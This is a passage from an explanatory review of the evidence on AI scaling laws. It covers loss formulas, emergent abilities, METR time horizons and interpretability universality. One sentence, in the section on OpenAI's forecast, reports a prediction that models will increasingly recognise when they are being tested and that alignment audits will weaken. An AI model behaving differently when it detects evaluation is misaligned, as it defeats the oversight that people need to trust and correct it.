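In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered Hoffmann's data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. The original constants fitted the points poorly and conflicted with Hoffmann's other two methods. Their confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The original fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit agreed with the other two methods.

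Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the recovered data and obtained E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. For Chinchilla, these constants give a loss of 1.97, only 0.04 above the original figure, but the floor is higher and the data penalty is 0.074, less than half the original 0.163. The difference in predicted loss grows with extrapolation, as in Goodman's riddle, where hypotheses that agree on the observed cases disagree on new ones. For a model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and 100 times its data, the original constants give 1.75 and the new ones 1.85. That gap is about half the improvement the original fit predicts, which matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for the larger model.

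Leaving out the floor causes a larger error. Suppose a model is so big that its loss is just the floor plus the data penalty. With Hoffmann's original constants, the loss is 2.34 at 10 billion tokens and 1.87 at a trillion. A pure power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.05, far below the 0.28 used to calculate the data penalty. In real data from six Pythia models, Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. They expect that it had the same effect on the exponent of 0.07 that a 2020 study reported for language. The short version of the law, L = aC^(−α), is therefore wrong for language models even if the version with a floor is right.

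The formula with a floor also has problems. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict loss from N and D, its squared error on unseen runs was about half that of Hoffmann's formula. Separate curves for each model size fitted even better, with data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. More constants always improve a fit, but that much variation suggests that the data exponent, β, changes with model size. The advice on model size held up better than the constants. The exponent for the best size was 0.48 with the neural network and 0.51 with the refitted formula, so a developer would choose a similar model size with either.

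### Curves that bend

A single power law with a floor can't describe a curve whose slope changes partway. In 2022 Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a "broken" power law for such cases. With one break, it is

L − E = b x^(−c₀) [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

where x is the resource, such as compute. Far below the break at d, the exponent is c₀. Far above it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁, and f sets how gradual the change is. If c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.2, for example, a tenfold increase in x cuts the excess loss by 21% well before the break and by 50% well after it.

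Every extra break adds three constants, so with enough breaks the formula can follow almost any smooth curve. It therefore describes a change of slope well after the fact but is poor at predicting one. If the break is sharp and lies beyond the largest model trained so far, the existing runs contain almost no information about d, the position of the break. Meeting the conditions for a robust law would require deriving d from something other than the loss curve.

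### What changes the exponents

If the exponents were the same for every training recipe, a better recipe could only lower A or B. Lowering A reduces the model-size term by the same proportion at every size, while raising α reduces it by a proportion that grows with size. A hundredfold increase in parameters cuts this term to a fifth when α is 0.35 and to a tenth when α is 0.5.

The data affect at least one exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a series of increasingly complex artificial languages. In the simplest, each token depended only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from real web text. The exponent for model size averaged 0.98 on that language, but was 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 on text from a two-layer transformer. The exponent for data changed much less, from 0.55 to 0.46. A developer who switches to a different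 kind of data therefore can't assume that the old exponents still hold.

Early signs suggest that the training method also matters. On real web text, the exponent for model size was about 0.35 under the standard way of scaling weights and learning rates, and about 0.5 under maximal update parameterisation, the set of scaling rules associated with Greg Yang's Tensor Programs. If this result holds for larger models, developers should put more of any extra compute into data than Hoffmann advised. Barkeshli and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The two sets of runs also differed in batch size and sequence length, so the scaling rules may not explain the whole difference.

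The NanoGPT speedrun provides other evidence on recipes, though only about speed at a single model size. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. A law that related loss to training time in 2024 would now overestimate the time needed to reach that loss by a factor of more than 20. The contest can't show whether the exponents have changed, because that requires runs at several sizes.

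### Calculating an exponent in advance

An exponent calculated from the text itself, instead of fitted to a loss curve, is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, and it should change by a known amount when the text changes. Checking that prediction is a decisive test of whether theorists understand a scaling law or have only described it.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, carried out such a test for the case in which data, and not model size or compute, limits performance. Their argument begins with how much distant words reveal about each other. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−b). In a sample of P tokens, random noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use a token n places back only while n^(−b) is larger than P^(−1/2),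 and the furthest useful distance is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2b))

More context also makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^(−g). Replacing n with n* gives

L − E ∝ P^(−g/(2b))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, measured g was 0.325 and b was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. Ten times the data should extend the useful distance 3.7-fold and cut the excess loss by 35%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, so the same increase in data should cut the excess loss by 28%. Cagnetta's group then compared these predictions with the loss curves of transformers trained from scratch. The measured range overlapped the predicted one in up to 10 of 12 fits for TinyStories and in all 8 for WikiText. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context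 lengths should fall onto a single curve after rescaling, and they did so closely. In one architecture, though, the match looked better with a value of b below the measured range.

The prediction has no adjustable constants, but it still requires training some models. The group could obtain b by counting pairs of tokens, but there are far too many possible passages to obtain g by counting, so it estimated g from the losses of trained models. This would be circular if g depended on the model. However, several kinds of network gave consistent values of g, as did a method that only looks up matching passages, which suggests that g is a property of the text.

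The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within range. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this for distances of up to 12 tokens, and expect it to fail in shallow networks. They compare networks that share an exponent to a universality class in physics. Architectures in the same class would differ in A or B but not in how steeply loss falls. So far they have tested the theory only where the useful distance is a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText the correlations themselves follow a broken power law whose slope changes at around 32 tokens, and the prediction relied on the part before the change. If the theory holds at longer distances, the loss curve should bend once the useful distance passes that point, and researchers could calculate the position of the bend in advance.

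Power laws in text can't be the only cause of power laws in loss. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links. Nothing in these data follows a power law, but the loss still did, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the loss considerably better than an exponential curve. Counting how often each point follows another would give a data exponent of 1, so the transformers gained less from extra data than counting would.

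This does not refute Cagnetta's theory, because in a random walk only the current point matters, so the stretch of useful context does not lengthen and the theory's mechanism does not apply. But it does mean that at least two mechanisms can produce a power law, so the shape of a loss curve alone is weak evidence for either. The value of the exponent is more informative, but hard to compare between studies. Barkeshli and colleagues measured a data exponent of about 0.5 on web text, roughly three times what Cagnetta's theory gives for stories and encyclopedia articles. However, they fitted a floor, whereas Cagnetta's group rescaled the whole loss, and they used contexts of only 50 to 100 tokens, which may be too short for the theory to apply. Nobody has yet calculated an exponent for a leading model's training data and then checked it.

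### OpenAI's loss record

Most loss curves for leading models are trade secrets, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post showing how well the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predict held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or a probability of about 40%, and the newest models have losses below 0.8. A model that Pachocki credits with breakthroughs in mathematics had a loss of 0.76, or a probability of about 47%.

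METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted these losses with two straight lines that meet at a break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

The steady yearly trend has failed as a law, because the earlier rate averages over very uneven progress. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5, a larger drop than three years at 0.022 a year would produce. The loss then stayed almost flat for two years. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3. GPT-4.5, a larger model, reached 0.876. A line fitted at the end of 2025 would have badly underestimated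 progress in 2026, and extrapolating from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone would have badly overestimated it for the two years after GPT-4.

The formula has not failed with it. At a fixed recipe, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the excess loss shrinks by the same fraction every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller. An acceleration therefore requires compute to grow faster than before or the recipe to improve. Telling these apart requires knowing how much compute each model took. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one.

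This gap in the record is worse because OpenAI does not know how unpredictable its code is, so the loss floor is unknown. Suppose that excess loss falls as C^(−0.17), as it roughly does in the refits of Hoffmann's data. A drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would then take about 3 times the compute if the floor is zero, 13 times if it is 0.5, and 1,200 times if it is 0.7. The exponent for code may well be different, but the same two points on the chart are compatible with very different amounts of extra compute.

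OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The LessWrong user gw (2026) reached a similar view from public information in *gw's Shortform*, and criticised METR for leaving it out. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If this is right, the break came from applying a backlog of research, and the rate of progress since February 2026 predicts 2027 no better than the earlier rate predicted 2026. Pachocki thinks another burst of progress could come as soon as 2027 if AI begins to make fundamental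 discoveries about pretraining.

Anthropic published its own loss curve two weeks later, in a post by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now the company's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes a large drop in loss for an unreleased model from November 2026. It also quotes another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less, and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. This suggests that much of Anthropic's recent progress came from better training recipes, which change the constants in the scaling law. The evidence is indirect, because the total for each model combines pretraining with later training.

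In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such a forecast uses small runs of the same recipe, so it relies on the formula, not the yearly trend. It doesn't cover gains made after pretraining, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without lowering this loss.

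### Can the measurements be trusted?

Loss per token depends on how a tokeniser divides the text. Suppose one tokeniser splits a file into 300 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total loss of 270. If another splits the same file into 270 longer tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but an average of 1.00. OpenAI changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o, and the blog thezvi notes that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 could be an artefact of the change. But a change made in 2024 can't by itself explain a break in 2026.

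The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI admits, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out. Since every model is tested on the same code, an unusually easy or hard sample would tend to lower or raise all the losses together, changing the curve's level more than its shape. The small size matters more for differences of a few thousandths, such as that between GPT-4o and o3, than for a fall of more than 0.1.

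A change in the training data is harder to dismiss. A model that trains on more code will predict code better, even if it improves at nothing else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices behind gains in pretraining, and OpenAI warns that, because of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on, their performance on code is a poor guide to their general abilities. If the share of code rose in 2026, part of the acceleration would be specific to this test. The same models' losses on ordinary prose would show whether it was.

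OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses also cannot be compared directly, because the companies use different data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Microsoft came closer to a shared measurement by testing its MAI-2 base model, with OpenAI's permission, on the same held-out code and with the same tokeniser as OpenAI. It reported a loss of 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies with different tokenisers report loss per byte of text. This would remove the effect of token length, but the companies would still need a test set that all of them can use.

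## Observation across scale: can new abilities be predicted?

A developer can forecast a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. The GPT-3 family's loss fell smoothly while its translation scores jumped, and larger models seemed to gain abilities just as suddenly on many other tasks. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real and whether anyone could have predicted them.

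### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a narrower version of Steinhardt's idea, and collects dozens of cases. On a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Techniques could also be emergent, as when asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only from about 100 billion parameters.

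Flat performance across smaller models can mislead researchers about what larger ones will do. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the next-token objective was to blame. But Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

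Wei's group warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, because better data can lower it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it had more training text and better filtering. A law about parameter counts based on the 2022 observations would soon have failed.

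### How a harsh score creates a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with size. If an answer has n tokens, errors are independent and only a perfect answer counts, then

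share of exact answers = pⁿ

For ten tokens, as in the earlier example of ten-digit answers, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

As models grow, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but completely correct answers seem to appear suddenly. If a model has a 0.50 chance of getting each token right, it gets only one in 1,024 ten-token answers completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it will probably score zero and look as if it can't do the task.

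Schaeffer's group checked this on GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that checks only whether the right option received the highest probability. The group also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

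### What the metric argument leaves open

The argument explains why a curve can be sharp, but predicting the curve still requires a forecast of p for the larger model, and the harsh score magnifies any error in that forecast. A developer who forecasts a p of 0.90 will expect 35% exact answers, but will see 60% if p turns out to be 0.95. Wei's group had anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models that scored near chance, but they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would rise.

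The harsh score, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, is also often the one that matters. For example, a bank transfer can go to the wrong account if one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong.

Some jumps in ability still appear when the scoring has no built-in cut-off. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart and a set of school mathematics problems in both languages, the models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the group found the same threshold when they tracked the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous measure. However, the Brier score, another continuous measure,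 began to improve before the threshold, although the group argue that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task.

Chance explains another part of the pattern. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The clusters remained when the group measured error on a continuous scale. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so their graph jumps wherever one run lands in the lower cluster and the next in the upper one. Across many runs, the share that succeeded rose gradually once the network had a minimum capacity, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

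Zhao's group found the same split in real language models. They reset the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters 80 times and, after each reset, trained it further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Only some of the copies learned to give valid multiple-choice answers. A model three times as large learned the format every time. Part of the jump in MMLU scores may therefore come from learning the answer format rather than from gaining knowledge.

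In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect jumps with scale to sudden changes in training. They followed the public Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten random starts at each size, as these learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability arrived abruptly, at a different step in each run. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and some of the smallest had not acquired it by the end of training. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version just before it, the earlier version gained most of the ability. Anyone who compared only the finished models would have seen a jump with scale, although the sudden change happened during training, within individual runs.

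These results suggest a better candidate law, in which the probability that a training run produces a given ability rises smoothly with model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking any claim of emergence against different metrics, subsets of the questions, prompts and mechanisms. Claims should also be checked against different random starts. The law would be hard to use for the largest models, because a company that trains only one such model sees only one outcome.

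### From loss to task scores

Du's group found that models with equal loss had nearly equal task scores, whatever their size, as long as they shared training text, tokeniser and architecture. This suggests forecasting in two steps, first predicting loss from compute and then predicting a task score from loss.

The second step often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved along a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse which training data looked better. On a conversational question-answering test, training on one web collection looked better than on another when loss was measured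 on web text, but worse when it was measured on computer code.

Two well-run studies can also disagree. Lourie's group compared ten tasks that appeared in two sets of experiments and found clearly different trends in three of them. On a test of common sense, one set of models improved steadily while the other changed direction. Some differences had simple causes. For example, one trend looked flat because the models covered too narrow a range of loss to show it. The 39% therefore describes current practice and is not an upper limit.

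Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.05. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families. On a science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. This fell to 40% of questions when they compared the right answer with the wrong options, and marking answers as right or wrong lowered it further. The Brier score,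 which had smoothed away jumps in the 2023 study, did not restore predictability, because forecasting it also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's accuracy from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The paper reports an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, against 3.56% for a standard formula, and the method also worked on model families it had not seen. But it extrapolates from existing scores, and if every model so far is at chance, those scores carry little information about when that will change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy often followed a simple power law of compute under controlled conditions, and others in which training on the test tasks made scores look more predictable.

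Poor tuning may cause some of the failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters. They saw no scaling law for loss when they tried 4 settings per model size, but obtained an accurate one with 256. They argue that forecasts of task scores have the same problem and make it worse. They also rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who extended Du's work by finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures or tokenisers differ. This strong regularity can show that two models are about equally able, but it doesn't predict what either can do before the first one exists.

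### Trends that turned round

On some tasks, larger models did worse. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) gives the example of TruthfulQA, on which larger models were more likely to prefer a popular misconception to the truth. A later contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, identified eleven more such tasks, using models of up to 280 billion parameters.

Larger models soon broke the trend on most of the tasks. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much compute as any in the contest. Performance declined steadily on only four of the eleven tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved. They attribute the dip to distractor tasks. If a question contains the word "not", for example, a small model may guess. A medium-sized model, though more capable, may score lower because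 it answers as if "not" were missing, while a large one may take the word into account.

The recovery was incomplete. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest's report, notes that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the tasks. On another task, performance first rose with size and then fell. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reversed the decline on one task, but according to the contest report, it was unclear whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as its predecessors. This difficulty arises when nobody has specified in advance which models a law covers.

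Larger models still do worse on some individual problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat models of 70 billion or more, by 66% to 42% on average. The gap is partly this large because the study picked problems on which small models were ahead. The claim that larger models do better on most tasks has held up well, but the more precise claim that they do worse on eleven particular tasks failed at the next jump in scale.

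### OpenAI's thresholds and its forecast

In OpenAI's November 2026 post, Pachocki compared the models' loss on the company's own code with their abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation; GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively; and a later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those values. He still expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would typically give the correct token a probability of about 50%. He does not know what those abilities will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

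As it stands, the forecast is almost impossible to disprove because it specifies a range of loss but no ability. Almost any striking new skill would confirm it, and if none appeared, a supporter could say that nobody had yet looked in the right place. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made the same complaint about the strong scaling hypothesis. Pachocki's post also contains two more specific predictions that researchers could measure: current methods of auditing alignment will work less well, and models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

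The three earlier pairs are also weak support for the idea of thresholds, because Pachocki matched them after the fact. Further training improved as loss fell, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet the reasoning models can do much more, which Pachocki lists as a weakness of the measure. A model could therefore acquire the next transformative ability through further training alone, at a loss of 0.76, without reaching 0.70.

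A model might also reach 0.70 mainly by training on more code, without becoming more capable in general. Lourie's results show how much can depend on the choice of test text. If the unknown floor is above 0.70, loss will never reach that level and the forecast can never be tested. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability near the floor. This is plausible, but it makes the forecast even more flexible, because it weakens the link between a given drop in loss and a given gain in ability.

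A stricter version would predict that a model with a loss of 0.70 passes a named test while one with a loss of 0.76 fails it after the same further training. For mathematics, the test could be a fixed list of open problems. Models from other companies would also help test whether equal loss goes with equal ability when the training data differ, which Du's result doesn't show because it held the data fixed. Microsoft's MAI-2, for example, had about the same loss as GPT-5.6 Sol on the same code.

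### Trends over time

Another kind of regularity leaves out size and loss and relates ability to the calendar. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It fits a curve that can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs and k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. With k = 1 and a horizon of two hours, for example, the agent would complete two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, h measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

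In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold a year before 2024.

Epoch AI found a similar break in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose by about 8.3 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024, and by about 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. The evidence that the pace changed is fairly good, but the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could have come as early as March 2023. Epoch did not test the data against a smooth exponential, which would have no break. The same method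 applied to METR's horizons gives a 40% speed-up in October 2024, before METR published its seven-month trend.

A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), links the break to a change of method. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the rest. On three of four measures, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The old rate of improvement therefore stopped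 holding when the method changed, perhaps only in the areas that the new method targeted.

The rate may have changed again since. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a benchmark index, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in compute is not the reason. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but calls that figure very uncertain. It also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the unreleased models make it hard to read the change as a single step up with no lasting change of pace,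 though someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that reading.

This is some evidence against a forecast in *METR Time Horizons* that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute, though the forecast concerns a different measure and still has a year to run. It at least proposes a mechanism that could be shown to be wrong, whereas a trend line fitted by release date gives no reason to expect the next model to fall on it.

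### What the time trends measure

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best agents. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent solves nearly every task, the data put only a weak upper limit on h. Understanding AI notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. Choices of analysis also affect long horizons more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, some recent horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier ones changed less.

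Epoch's index has no natural unit, so a ten-point rise may not mean the same gain in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top. A change in its slope could partly reflect how the benchmarks are combined. The index and the time horizon also both depend heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

Critics object that the tasks are too artificial. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer scores every task, that no task involves other agents, and that few penalise mistakes or limit resources. He also considers METR's sample of people small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. METR acknowledges most of the differences from real work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. These problems are good reasons to distrust the horizon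 as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary job, but weaker reasons to distrust the trend, because a constant bias would shift every model's horizon without changing the doubling time.

Records of real use can test whether the bias stays constant. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that it doesn't. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models completed at an 80% success rate in the company's own work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Five months is a short record, and the mix of tasks that staff give a model can change as the model improves. But if the gap keeps widening, METR's trend will hold only for self-contained tasks with a clear test of success, which is a narrower domain than its users assume.

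## Interpretability: do the same internal structures recur?

Interpretability researchers study how a network works internally, which losses and test scores don't show. Two models with the same loss could in principle work in completely different ways. If they do, researchers will have to start their analysis again with every new model.

### Features and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three claims about neural networks. The first is that networks consist of features, such as a curve or a dog's head, and that each feature corresponds to a direction. For each input, a layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers, its activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, and the point's position along it shows how strongly the feature is present. The second claim is that the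 weights connect features into circuits. In the image network InceptionV1, for example, a car detector responds to windows above wheels. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

Olah's group gave detailed evidence for the first two claims. They supported their account of curve detectors with seven arguments, and even made a new detector by setting its weights by hand, which behaved much like the original. They called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and one other simple feature in several image networks, including some trained on a different set of photographs. If universality held, they thought, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

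Universality can also hold at one level and fail at another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels: two networks may give the same outputs, use the same algorithm, represent the same information or contain the same individual parts. Two networks that sort lists could use the same algorithm without having any neurons in common.

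### Networks that learn group operations

Small mathematical tasks let researchers compare whole algorithms. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine the elements of a group. One such group is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where doing any two rearrangements in succession is equivalent to doing a single one. The network receives rearrangements a and b and has to output the combined rearrangement.

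Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks learn to do the same. They look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score every possible answer c by adding up the diagonal of the matrix for "combine a and b, then undo c". In the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, this sum equals the number of objects back in their original places, minus one. It reaches its maximum of 4 only when all five objects are back, meaning c is correct. The circular method that Nanda's group found in networks that add numbers is a special case, with rotations as the matrices.

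A group usually has several such representations, so different networks can learn different ones. Strong universality would mean that all networks trained in similar ways learn the same representations, and weak universality that they share only the general method. Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random starts each, and ran 50 random starts on the rearrangements of five objects. They found the matrix method in every network, but the representations varied. Most often a network learned two, typically the standard one and a simpler one that records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. Others learned more, or different ones, and none of the 50 learned the six-dimensional representation. This is evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

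Researchers dispute even the shared method. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explained the same kind of network by cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then found structure missing from both this account and Chughtai's, and argued that neither fully explained the networks' behaviour. Chughtai's account had passed a demanding test, since removing the standard representation of the combined rearrangement raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. The test showed that this component mattered, but not that the account fully described how the network used it. Researchers revised their explanation of a network with one hidden layer twice in two years, so claims that much larger networks share an algorithm need caution.

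### Neurons and attention heads in language models

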